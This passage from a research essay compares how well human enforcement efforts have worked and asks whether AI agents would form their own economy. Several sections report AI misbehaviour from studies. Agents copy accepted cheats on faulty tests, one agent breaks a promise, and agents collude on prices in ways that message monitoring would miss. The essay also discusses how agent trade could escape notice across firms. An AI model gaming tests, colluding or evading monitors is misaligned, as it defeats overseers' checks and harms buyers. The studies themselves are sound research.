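The listing reduced the use of Tornado Cash while it lasted, even though no one could switch the programs off. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found an immediate and lasting fall in transaction volume and user diversity. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, complied by freezing about $75,000 worth at the listed addresses, and the companies hosting the website and the code took them down. Lawful users had the most reason to leave, since they risked prosecution and gained only a little privacy. The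 North Korean hackers were already under sanctions, and they returned to Tornado Cash in 2024.

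## Which enforcement methods have worked, and at what cost?

The sanctions on Tornado Cash deterred lawful users more than North Korean hackers, because the two groups had different things to gain and lose. A simple calculation of such gains and losses also helps explain why some bans and reporting duties have greatly changed behaviour while others have mostly raised costs.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

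The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. In a simple version, someone who cares only about money evades a rule if

gain > cost of the workaround + chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a control ban is in force, and a developer can make $3,000 a year by letting an agent run its own account. He pays a nominee $500 a year to open it. The chance of detection is 1% a year and the fine is $10,000, so the expected fine is $100 a year. His total expected cost is $600, well below the $3,000 he makes, so he breaks the law. Doubling the fine raises that cost to only $700. To deter him with a fine alone, the legislature would have to set it above $250,000. If he has only $15,000, he couldn't pay most of that fine, so the threat of it might not stop him.

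Now suppose the law also penalises the bank. The bank earns $50 a year from the nominee's account and faces a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine, an expected loss of $1,000, so it closes any account that looks like this one. The developer then needs a more convincing nominee or a less careful bank. If that costs him $3,000 a year, he gives up, even though his own fine hasn't changed.

Like a bank facing secondary sanctions, this bank has a large lawful business to protect, and supervising it takes fewer resources than finding thousands of developers. But the calculation also predicts harm to lawful customers. The bank loses only $50 when it closes a lawful customer's account, so it will close many of them rather than risk keeping one that breaks the ban.

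The model leaves out a good deal. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime suggests that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. People also obey some rules because they think they're fair, as Radford's fellow prisoners did with the toiletries. Neither point helps much with an AI agent, which can't go to prison and can lose only what it holds. Any larger penalty has to fall on a person or a firm.

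### Cutting off spammers' card payments

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. Between August and October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. They identified the sellers behind the sites offering drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software, then bought from them with prepaid Visa cards. The card issuer told them which bank had received each payment.

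In a card sale, the buyer's bank normally sends the money through the Visa or Mastercard network to the seller's bank, called the acquirer, which pays the seller. The acquirer has to cover refunds if the seller disappears, so many acquirers refuse risky businesses. Levchenko and colleagues traced 76 purchases of spam-advertised goods to 13 acquirers. Three of these handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume.

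Domain registration was concentrated too, with a single Russian company registering almost 40% of the names. But a spammer could buy a new name for under a dollar, while a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange and required a bank willing to take the risk. Concentration helps enforcers only if evaders can't easily switch providers. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) finds the same pattern in later research on cybercrime, where accounts and web traffic are cheap but ways to cash out are scarce.

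*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) examined what happened when sellers lost their banks. Over about two years, the team attempted 676 orders from 40 sales programmes, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling pirated software, and 429 went through. During that time, owners of the copied brands had begun making test purchases and complaining to the card networks. The networks identified the seller's bank, known as the acquirer, and could fine it if it kept the seller. The table shows what the team found when it next tried to buy from a programme that had stopped using a merchant account.

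| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints usually led to a seller losing its bank, in most cases within 30 days. They seem to have stopped some software sellers altogether, but these figures provide no evidence that they stopped drug sellers. The numbers are small, and this was not an experiment, because the brand owners chose whom to complain about. Some orders may also have failed because sellers recognised the researchers.

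But the sellers' own messages support the software result. One programme told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a Russian-language forum participant wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", meaning the trade in pirated software. McCoy and colleagues attribute this result to the persistence of one large software company, which complained about every seller and complained again each time a seller found a new account. Complaints about drugs were patchier, and the drug trade was larger and more profitable.

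Even a seller who found another bank could lose a lot of money. Acquirers that accepted risky sellers commonly held back 10% of the sellers' revenue for 90 to 180 days. A programme selling $1 million of drugs a month could have as much as $600,000 held by its bank, and would probably forfeit it if the bank closed the account over a complaint.

Sellers adapted in several ways. Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about copies of it. Drug sellers increasingly disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of drug transactions with the wrong category code rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% in the last two months of the study. Some programmes tried to exclude test buyers by asking new customers for photo identification, but an advertiser for one of them complained that only about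 10% of his orders were going through.

Sellers tried replacing cards with Western Union, electronic cheques, PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success, because ordinary shoppers wanted to pay by card. This part of the result is probably the least applicable today, because a buyer who already holds stablecoins could easily pay without a card, and so could an AI agent.

The method has continued on a larger scale. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that, since 2012, a coalition of brand owners had helped close over 4,900 merchant accounts that had served 200,000 websites. But the coalition's records showed three large state-controlled Chinese banks processing payments for counterfeiters. McCoy (2016) described payment processors that had learned to filter out test purchases and that shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

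The card networks may also be less strict than the method requires. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* reports that the networks almost never cut off a bank for handling fraudulent payments, and that banks typically pass their fines on to the seller. A bank that can pass on its fines has little reason to turn away risky sellers, who may treat the fines as a business expense.

There is less evidence about harm to lawful businesses. According to the brand owners' coalition, IACC (2023), sellers who lose an account are listed in a shared database of terminated merchants, which makes it hard for them to open another. A shop listed by mistake would presumably have the same difficulty. PaymentsJournal's *VPN Providers Whip Up Sound and Fury* (2013) describes a privacy service, iPredator, that lost its card processing. A Swedish payment company had made the decision, though the technology press blamed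 Visa and Mastercard. When several firms can each refuse a customer, the customer may not know which one to appeal to.

### Bank data for tax authorities

Tax authorities once had to suspect someone before they could ask a foreign country about that person's bank account. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD drew up in 2014, banks and other financial firms identify their foreign customers and report those customers' balances and income every year. Each firm reports to its own tax authority, which forwards the information to the customer's tax authority. In 2024, authorities exchanged data on over 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025).

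The standard doesn't ban holding money abroad, so a tax evader can keep the account and comply by declaring the income and paying tax on it.

The best evidence on its effects comes from Denmark. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched about 650,000 bank reports a year to the income, wealth and foreign transfers of the Danish population. They measured how much hidden money returned to Denmark by comparing the transfers people made from their own foreign accounts with the payments they received from others abroad, which the new rules gave no reason to change.

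The researchers estimate that without the standard, Danes would have had about 30 billion kroner hidden in foreign accounts in their own names in 2019. Owners brought 44% of this back to Denmark and began declaring another 20%. A further 12% became visible to the tax authority, although most of it was still untaxed, and 24% stayed hidden. They estimate that evasion fell by about 70% overall, with a plausible range of 56% to 95%. Their least certain figure is the amount of hidden wealth, but a separate method that didn't use the bank reports gave a similar total of 27 billion kroner.

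The extra tax was at least 7.7 times what the system cost the Danish tax authority and the banks. But some people whose banks had reported them declared nothing until they received a letter or were audited.

The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report* estimates that offshore evasion has fallen by a factor of about three worldwide. Households still keep the equivalent of 10% of world GDP in tax havens, but only about a quarter of it now escapes tax. The worldwide scenarios build on the Danish results, so they don't independently confirm them. Parrinello (2026) cautions in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* that other countries may not do as well. He cites research in which strict enforcement by a tax haven increased the return of hidden money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect.

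Leaked records from an Isle of Man bank show how money could go unreported. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied about 4,500 of the bank's customers. For 81% of the wealth held by residents of participating countries, the duty to report fell on someone other than the bank, such as an investment adviser or a trust company. Some customers controlled the firm that was supposed to report them.

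The bank was responsible for the other 19%, and its reports covered about half of that. Loopholes in the rules accounted for most of the rest. For example, a company that counted as an active business could keep its owners from being reported if it was based in the right place. The bank reported nearly all the money that people held in their own names, so the system worked well against customers who had not hidden behind a company. This was only one bank, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have known things about its customers that the leak didn't reveal.

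Some owners moved their money into assets that the standard didn't cover. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2025), in *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate*, found that people with offshore wealth replaced financial assets with British property, which was legal to own and which banks wouldn't report. Parrinello puts the amount at about $45 billion, or 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016.

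In 2022 Britain required offshore companies that owned property there to name their owners in a public register. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025), in *The End of Londongrad*, found that purchases by companies from tax havens then fell relative to those by other foreign companies. They found no strong evidence that buyers had switched to suspicious British companies, though some buyers still concealed their identities. By January 2026, 50 countries had agreed to exchange data on property and 75 on cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency rules require exchanges and wallet providers to report, so they don't cover someone who keeps their own key and uses neither.

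People who had always paid their taxes seem to have lost little, mainly some privacy. Americans living abroad are the main exception. Under a separate American law, foreign banks face a heavy tax on their US income if they don't report American customers, and some banks closed those customers' accounts to avoid the trouble. Poorer countries have also lost out, because a country can receive data only if it is able to send it.

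### The order to surrender gold

On April 5, 1933, US President Roosevelt's *Executive Order 6102* (1933) prohibited "the hoarding of gold coin, gold bullion, and gold certificates", which millions of people could hide at home. Owners had until May 1 to hand their gold to a bank, which paid them $20.67 an ounce in ordinary money. According to Coin World's *Government calls in American gold* (2015), people could keep jewellery, collectors' pieces and up to $100 worth of coins at face value. Anyone who kept more risked a fine of up to $10,000 and ten years in prison.

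Unlike the card and tax rules, the gold order put the main duty on the owner. Enforcers could find gold held in banks but not gold kept at home. In March 1933 the Federal Reserve had asked banks for lists of people who had recently withdrawn gold and not brought it back, and many people hurried to return it. A New York lawyer, Frederick Campbell, had left more than 5,000 ounces with Chase National Bank, which refused to give it back. Prosecutors charged him with hoarding. The prosecution failed because the wrong official had signed the order, but the government eventually got the gold.

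People who obeyed lost out when the price of gold rose. According to *Executive Order 6102*, a page by the gold dealer Bullion Trading LLC, the government raised the official price by 69% nine months later, to $35 an ounce. A family that kept back $1,000 in coins, or about 48 ounces, would have had gold worth about $1,690 at the new price. Leaving aside prison and the loss of the gold, even the maximum fine would have cancelled out the expected gain only if the chance of detection was at least about 7%. However, the family couldn't lawfully sell the coins in the United States, and Americans did not regain the general right to own gold until the end of 1974.

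Nobody knows how many people disobeyed. In January 1934, $287 million in gold coin was still missing. The Federal Reserve assumed that these coins had left circulation years before, and subtracted them from its figures for 1914 to 1933. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz instead concluded, in a footnote that Econlib quotes, that people had illegally kept most of them. By their estimate, lost coins, unrecorded exports and coins returned since 1934 explained less than half of the $287 million.

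Friedman and Schwartz's conclusion is plausible, but they reached it by elimination, and it depends on a guess about how many coins people had lost over several decades. If they are right, people secretly kept something like 7 to 14 million ounces despite the threat of prison, although the $100 allowance made some of this gold legal under the original order.

The order did end the everyday use of gold as money. A shopkeeper who accepted a gold coin could no longer spend it openly or deposit it like ordinary money. So the government could control payments in gold far better than possession of it. The same is probably true of an AI agent with private keys. The agent can keep its coins secretly for years, but it has to deal with someone else to use them.

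### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining, like running large AI systems, requires specialised hardware and a lot of electricity. Miners' computers compete to add the next batch of payments to the bitcoin ledger by making enormous numbers of guesses, and the winner receives new coins. In May 2021 a committee of China's State Council announced a crackdown on mining. Several provinces closed mines over the following weeks, and in September the central government banned new projects and ordered existing ones to wind down.

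A large cryptocurrency mine is hard to hide from the company that supplies its power. One common machine in 2021 drew about 3 kilowatts, so a mine with 10,000 of them would have used about 30 megawatts day and night, as much as a town. Chinese authorities therefore relied on power companies for much of the enforcement. In June 2021, Sichuan told them to cut off 26 suspected mines within days.

The immediate effect was large. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which uses miners' internet addresses to estimate their locations, put China's share of the world's mining power at about 75% in September 2019, 46% in April 2021 and zero by July 2021. In September 2021 its estimate rose back to 22%.

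Miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many had never stopped, and had routed their connections through other countries until they felt safer. So the figure of zero was probably wrong. But the bitcoin network's total computing power, which can be estimated without knowing where miners are, also fell by about half between May and July, so many mines did switch off.

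Most of that capacity then reappeared abroad. The worldwide total recovered by about the end of the year, and the United States became the largest mining country. Instead of evading the ban, owners could ship their machines to Texas or Kazakhstan and run them legally. The ban reduced mining in China, as intended, but did little lasting damage to mining worldwide.

Mining has also partly returned to China. In November 2025 Reuters reported an industry estimate that the country had about 14% of the world's mining power. The world's mining power had grown about sixfold since the ban, so China's 14% was probably more computing power than it had before, although newer machines need much less electricity for the same work. Some of the miners were in Xinjiang, where power stations produced more electricity than they could send elsewhere. A local government or power company with electricity to spare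 has little reason to turn away a customer. Even in 2021, officials in Jiangsu province traced about a fifth of the mining addresses they found to state bodies.

Much of the harm fell on people who had not broken the rules. Owners who had built mines when mining was legal had to sell or move their machines at short notice. Kazakhstan had power shortages after miners arrived. De Vries and colleagues estimated in *Joule* in 2022 that the renewable share of bitcoin's electricity fell from about 42% in 2020 to 25% in August 2021, because miners had lost access to Chinese hydropower.

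An AI data centre would be at least as easy to find as a large cryptocurrency mine. A single agent would be harder to find, because it may use a small part of a machine that the host also rents to lawful customers, and the electricity meter only records their combined use.

### How much dirty money do the rules catch?

Anti-money-laundering rules are the largest of these efforts and have achieved the least for their cost. They require banks to identify customers, monitor their transactions and report anything suspicious. The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that the rules cost criminals less than 0.1% of their proceeds, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. In round numbers, the authorities recover $3 billion of the $3 trillion in criminal proceeds each year, while banks and other businesses spend over $300 billion on compliance.

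Other estimates are also low. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime suggested in 2011 that governments seized about 0.2% of the money that criminals laundered. Europol, the EU's police agency, put final confiscations at about 1.1% of criminal profits in the EU.

The rules perform badly even if Pol greatly overestimated how much criminals earn. If they earned $1 trillion instead of $3 trillion, the authorities would still be recovering only 0.3%. Pol's precision can fairly be criticized, because nobody knows how much criminals earn. Levi, Reuter and Halliday went further in 2018, arguing that the available data were too poor to evaluate the rules at all.

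A better objection is that confiscation is only one purpose of the rules. They may also make crime less profitable by raising the price of laundering. If launderers charged 10% on $3 trillion a year, criminals would lose $300 billion even if the police recovered nothing. At 2%, they would lose $60 billion. The price would therefore be a useful measure, but there is no reliable data on it over time. FinCEN's evidence that Chinese networks undercut other launderers suggests that the price has fallen for at least some drug cartels.

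The economist Joras Ferwerda found in 2009 that countries with stricter anti-money-laundering policies tended to have less crime, particularly if they cooperated with other countries. These countries may also differ from the rest in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the policies deter crime.

Pol's ratio also omits some benefits, since investigators use banks' reports in cases where they never confiscate anything. Banks would also do some of the same checks without anti-money-laundering rules, to protect themselves against fraud. Bomare and Collin point out that these rules should already give banks most of the information they need for tax reporting. Some of the extra tax in Denmark may therefore be due to the same rules, which look like a waste of money when judged by confiscations.

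Banks face heavy pressure to stop money laundering. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion over its failures to prevent it. But a bank can see a payment without knowing that the money came from drugs. It can protect itself by reporting anything odd and closing accounts that might cause trouble, whether or not this catches anyone. American firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, far more than investigators could follow up. When banks decide that a type of customer isn't worth the risk, much of the harm falls on migrants, charities and money transfer companies such as Dahabshiil.

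### What the successes have in common

The campaigns against pirated software, hidden Danish wealth and large Chinese mines all worked through a limited number of firms that had a lawful business to protect. Britain's truck-law inspectors had the same advantage because they dealt with employers. The gold order depended on owners to report themselves, and it was least effective where no bank was involved.

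Putting the duty on firms is not enough, however, because anti-money-laundering rules do this too, with much larger fines than the card networks impose. The main difference is whether anyone can recognise a violation. A drug dealer's deposit can look the same as a restaurant's, but a test purchase shows which bank is serving a software pirate, and a large mine's electricity bill is hard to explain any other way. For tax reporting, a bank only needs to know who the customer is and how much is in the account, not whether the customer is honest. The Isle of Man bank did this almost perfectly for people who used their own names and much less well for companies.

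Researchers can only measure evasion that leaves some trace, so these cases may overstate how often enforcers can see what they are looking for. But outcomes also differed with visibility within the same programme, between accounts in a person's own name and accounts behind a company, so the pattern is less likely to result only from which cases could be studied.

The alternatives to evasion also matter. Danes could keep their money and pay tax on it, and Chinese miners could move abroad. Software pirates had no lawful version of their business, but their customers could easily buy from someone else, and few wanted to pay by Western Union. In each case, evaders needed the cooperation of someone for whom evasion was a poor option. Gold owners, by contrast, had to give up a large gain if they complied and needed only a hiding place to evade.

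Finally, the enforcers had a reason to persist. The software company was losing sales to pirates, and the Danish tax authority collected far more than it spent. Drug companies pursued their counterfeiters less consistently, with weaker results. In China, mining returned to places with surplus electricity, where the people most likely to notice the miners could make money by selling them power.

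## Would AI agents build an economy of their own?

Prisoners, migrants and Russian importers got around the rules because they wanted something the rules kept from them, but it is much less obvious that AI agents want anything similar. An agent will trade if someone tells it to, so the most useful evidence is how agents use money without instructions, and there is little of it so far.

### Shops and markets that people set up

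In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. With newer models, and software that showed what each item had cost, the shop mostly stopped having weeks at a loss. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful had made them act like a friend who wants to be nice.

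None of this means that Claudius wanted a profit, since its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, included "Your task is to generate profits". It also couldn't pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a human to check every purchase.

Within a year, Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, had moved on to AI-run stores and cafes (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). An agent called Luna opened a shop in San Francisco on a budget of $100,000. Luna chose the concept, set the prices and hired the staff, and it has a corporate card (Ryan, *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?*). Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Here too, Andon Labs had told the agent to make a profit.

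Agents can also trade with one another. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, none of which a human approved in advance. In parallel versions of the market, some employees unknowingly had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the people who lost out didn't notice. One agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for itself after an employee told it to buy itself a gift.

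In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a larger market, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses. Each customer's agent was told to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them only the three best matches. But all the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so a seller gained 10 to 30 times more from answering quickly than from offering a better deal. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of AI traders settled at the competitive price less reliably than markets of people.

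So agents can trade, if not always well. But in all of these experiments a person had given them the job.

### What agents do with money when nobody tells them

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated lakeside town in Nepal where 100 agents could work shifts, run businesses and buy food. In some runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. Almost two simulated weeks later, the gap the gift had opened between these agents and the rest was still 96.7% of its original size. The agents spent 3 or 4% of the gift, and even that may have been chance, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall. When the researchers raised tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times, but wages and menu prices barely moved.

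The agents may have kept their money because they had little they needed to buy, rather than to hoard it. They also rarely used some of their powers, changing a price about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run. Replacing the underlying model changed every outcome the researchers measured, so agents built on another model might have spent freely.

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran the closest thing to a proper test. They put six identical agents in each of several small worlds for 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of "energy", lost 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and dropped out at zero, so an idle agent would be gone by the thirteenth day. To earn more, agents competed for three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. They could send messages, hold elections and give one another energy, but nobody told them to trade, lend or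 keep their word.

In a trial world without paid work, the agents talked and voted but never transferred any energy. In 12 worlds with paid work, they made 86 transfers, although two of those worlds had none. Of these transfers, 34 went to agents who couldn't cover the next day's charge, and 30 of those kept the recipient alive past it. Agents also made loans, and they offered work in exchange for votes. One candidate promised a supporter a puzzle, won the election, gave all three puzzles to others, and later admitted that it had broken its promise.

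Zhang and Shang then ran four worlds in which running out of energy had no consequences. The agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference as long as running out still had consequences. This suggests that the need for energy matters more than the instruction, at least in worlds this small. But even when energy was worthless, the agents still competed for the puzzles and made 36 promises about who would get them. The models' training apparently led them to seek work whose reward was no longer useful.

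The agents had not invented their currency, however, because the experiment supplied the energy they used as money. *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, by Rohit and Imas, describes a test in which each agent started with one good and wanted a different one. Barter worked for a few agents, but with 8 to 12 of them, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Letting agents issue IOUs helped only a little, and the IOUs never became money, although the agents said in conversation that a common currency would be sensible. Every agent got what it wanted once the researchers supplied an exchange with money, whereas Radford's fellow prisoners had developed a currency without such help.

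Moltbook, a social network where people's AI agents post, also shows signs of a token economy. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes thousands of posts about minting new tokens, and calls this spontaneous. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counts 99,379 mentions of economic topics among 27,269 agents. But mentions aren't trades, and an agent's owner can tell it to promote a token and stands to make money if the price rises. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of what agents would do unprompted.

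The company Emergence AI ran five simulated worlds of ten agents each for just over two weeks, and Desmarais (2026) reports that some of the worlds descended into theft and collapse. According to Shaastra, these agents used a form of currency, but the currency was also part of the simulation. Language-model agents did not settle on a common token by themselves in any experiment described here. The loans in Zhang and Shang's worlds are the best example of agents running up debts without being asked to.

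### How one accepted cheat spreads

Whether a ban works also depends on whether agents obey it when they can see others break it without consequence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something similar in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault.

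Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When the record was still empty, 33% cheated, largely because one sentence in their instructions said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

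Rejecting the cheat afterwards helped only partly. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Early warnings from honest agents worked much better. Where the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents copied it without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still copied it after a warning.

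In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, however, every agent in those networks followed the rule.

If these results carry over to payments, the important moment is when an exchange first serves an agent it should have refused and other agents find out. Closing the account a month later would not undo all the damage. But it is far from certain that the results carry over. Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass, whereas most agents that need to pay for something can use their owner's card. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes rule-breaking outside such experiments that seems to have spread through a message board, but the agents involved may already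 have been looking for ways to cheat.

The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which suggests that training can produce agents that don't follow a bad example. But Vaid notes that in another team's tests, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A developer could hardly count on an agent that behaves well in one setting to behave well in another.

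### Do the human cases carry over?

The argument from human parallel economies is roughly that people trade despite a ban if they gain from it, have something to use as money, can rely on one another's promises, and can keep at least some of the trade hidden from the authorities. If AI agents meet the same conditions, they can be expected to do the same.

Agents could gain from trade because they need computing power, and how much they need varies even among agents running on the same model. Suppose one agent has $20 worth of prepaid server time that expires tonight, and another has run out halfway through a job. Both could benefit from a trade, as could two prisoners with identical parcels if only one of them smokes.

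But the prisoners had no one outside who could buy things for them. If both agents have owners, the owners can make the same exchange openly, and the agents gain nothing by hiding it. A separate economy helps an agent only if it has no owner, its owner is evading a ban, or it is pursuing something its owner wouldn't approve of. None of these applies to an AI office assistant whose employer pays for its computing. Unlike Zhang and Shang's agents, it keeps running even with no savings.

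Money is the easiest condition to meet because dollars, stablecoins and computing credits already exist. The failure of IOUs in Rohit and Imas's experiment would matter only if agents had to invent a currency. A dollar stablecoin costs almost nothing to store, and an agent has good reason to expect others to accept it. The same expectation made cigarettes work as money in the camps. A token that only agents accepted would have the same weakness as the rouble token A7A5, whose users still had to convert it into dollars.

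The remaining difference is that developers influence what agents seek. A camp commandant could not make prisoners stop wanting jam, but a company can train a model to ignore chances to save, or instruct it to return any surplus. If that worked reliably, a ban would have little demand to suppress. But developers have imperfect control over what models learn to seek, and a developer who wants an agent to accumulate money can train or instruct it to do so.

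### Why would an agent keep a promise?

AI agents differ from people most in what holds them to their promises. Hawala brokers pay their debts because they expect to deal with the same partners again, and they can't change identity as easily as an agent can. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose".

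Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), before AI agents had wallets. If a new name is free, a trader with a bad record can discard the old one and start again. Others therefore can't safely treat a newcomer much better than a known cheat, so honest newcomers have to accept poor terms until they have proved themselves.

The hawala example gives an idea of the cost. Karim had reason to honour a debt of up to $9,900 to Yusuf because defaulting would end their dealings for good. Now suppose a defaulter can return under a new name, but newcomers earn nothing for their first T months. With v again as the monthly profit ($100) and δ as the weight on next month (0.99), a debt D is safe only if

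D ≤ δv(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ)

The limit on what traders can lend one another is zero with no waiting period, about $580 with a six-month wait, and about $1,125 with a one-year wait. An honest newcomer gives up the same amount by waiting, so doubling the limit doubles what every honest newcomer must give up to join.

A newcomer could put down a deposit instead of waiting. But a deposit is an asset, so a ban on holding assets would make it harder for an agent to show it can be trusted. Friedman and Resnick suggested giving each person a single identifier that they can't replace. Anyone can start another thousand copies of a software agent, so this would work well only if the identifier belonged to the person or company behind them. That person or company would then have a reputation at stake, which might keep the agents honest, but the identifier would also make them easy to trace.

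Copying might make it easier to predict whether an agent will pay its debts. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model tend to act alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. If a thousand copies of an agent have paid their debts, the next copy probably will too, provided its developer hasn't changed the model or its instructions. But copies can also fail together. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or cheat, they all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same time.

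Agents can make some trades without trusting each other. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold a payment and release it when a condition is met. Marino and Juels point out that this can guarantee payment for delivered work. It works much better for conditions that software can check, such as whether a file has arrived, than for judgments of quality, such as whether a translation is good. It also ties up the buyer's money until the job is done, and most blockchains record the payment publicly.

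### Could they trade unnoticed?

In principle, software is far easier to monitor than a prison. Regmi and colleagues could account for every rupee in their simulated town at every hour, whereas no warden has ever been able to do the same for the mackerel that prisoners use as money. Zhang and Shang linked all 3,954 messages in their worlds to records of what the agents then did.

Identifying what the agents had agreed to took work, even with complete records. A simple text search for promises in Zhang and Shang's worlds found 169 candidates, but these included requests and hypothetical remarks. The researchers had to compare the messages with later votes and assignments to find the real commitments.

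Agents can also cooperate without an explicit agreement. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game in which each was supposed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. An inspector would have noticed this by comparing prices but not by reading messages.

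Outside a laboratory, nobody holds all the records. A hosting company can log the programs on its own machines, a bank sees payments through its own accounts, and two firms whose agents exchange favours may have no reason to compare logs. Someone who had both firms' logs and knew where to look could easily reconstruct the trade.

The table sets the human cases beside AI agents.

| Case | Gains from trade | What served as money | Why people kept promises | What could escape notice |
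|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner-of-war camps | Similar parcels, different tastes | Cigarettes | Traders lived together and would deal again | Quiet sales off the notice boards, trade with bribed guards |
| Prisons | Tobacco, food and services that the prison restricted | Mackerel, stamps, ramen, debt | Gangs answered for their members | Debts, and payments between relatives outside |
| Company scrip | Cash before payday | Scrip, at a discount | The company's store accepted it | Resale by workers, but hardly the issuer |
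| Hawala | Cheaper, faster or more secret transfers | Ordinary currencies, and debts between brokers | Future business, and the threat of a boycott | Debts that match no single payment |
| Sanctions | Goods and income that the sanctions blocked | Yuan, roubles, stablecoins | Commissions and repeat business, sometimes with a state behind them | Owners behind shell companies and ships |
| AI agents | Computing power and services, though owners can usually buy these openly | Dollars, stablecoins and credits that already exist | Weak where new names are cheap; deposits, smart contracts or a known owner can help | Little on one well-logged platform, more across several firms |

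The main obstacles to an economy of AI agents are that agents struggle to make promises others can trust, and that agents whose owners pay their bills have little to gain from trade. An economy of ownerless agents would probably start with small, immediate payments in existing currencies, because those need the least trust. Long chains of credit, like those among hawala brokers, seem much less likely unless someone with an established reputation vouches for the agents.

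### Who wants the money?

None of this may matter much, because the demand comes from people. Whenever an agent in these experiments handled real money, a person or company had supplied the money, the instructions or both. Marino and Juels describe a toolkit from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, offered on the grounds that "every AI Agent deserves a wallet", and a ready-made agent that launches tokens and promotes them. Buyers of these products presumably hope to make money for themselves. Qu and colleagues likewise expect the first self-supporting agents to share their income with a developer.

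Companies may also set up markets among agents simply because such markets work. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a Harvard project in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act and earn it back through useful contributions. The researchers use this to coordinate work on mathematics, finance and hardware design. A loosely drafted ban might cover such a market, even though running one need not involve any evasion.

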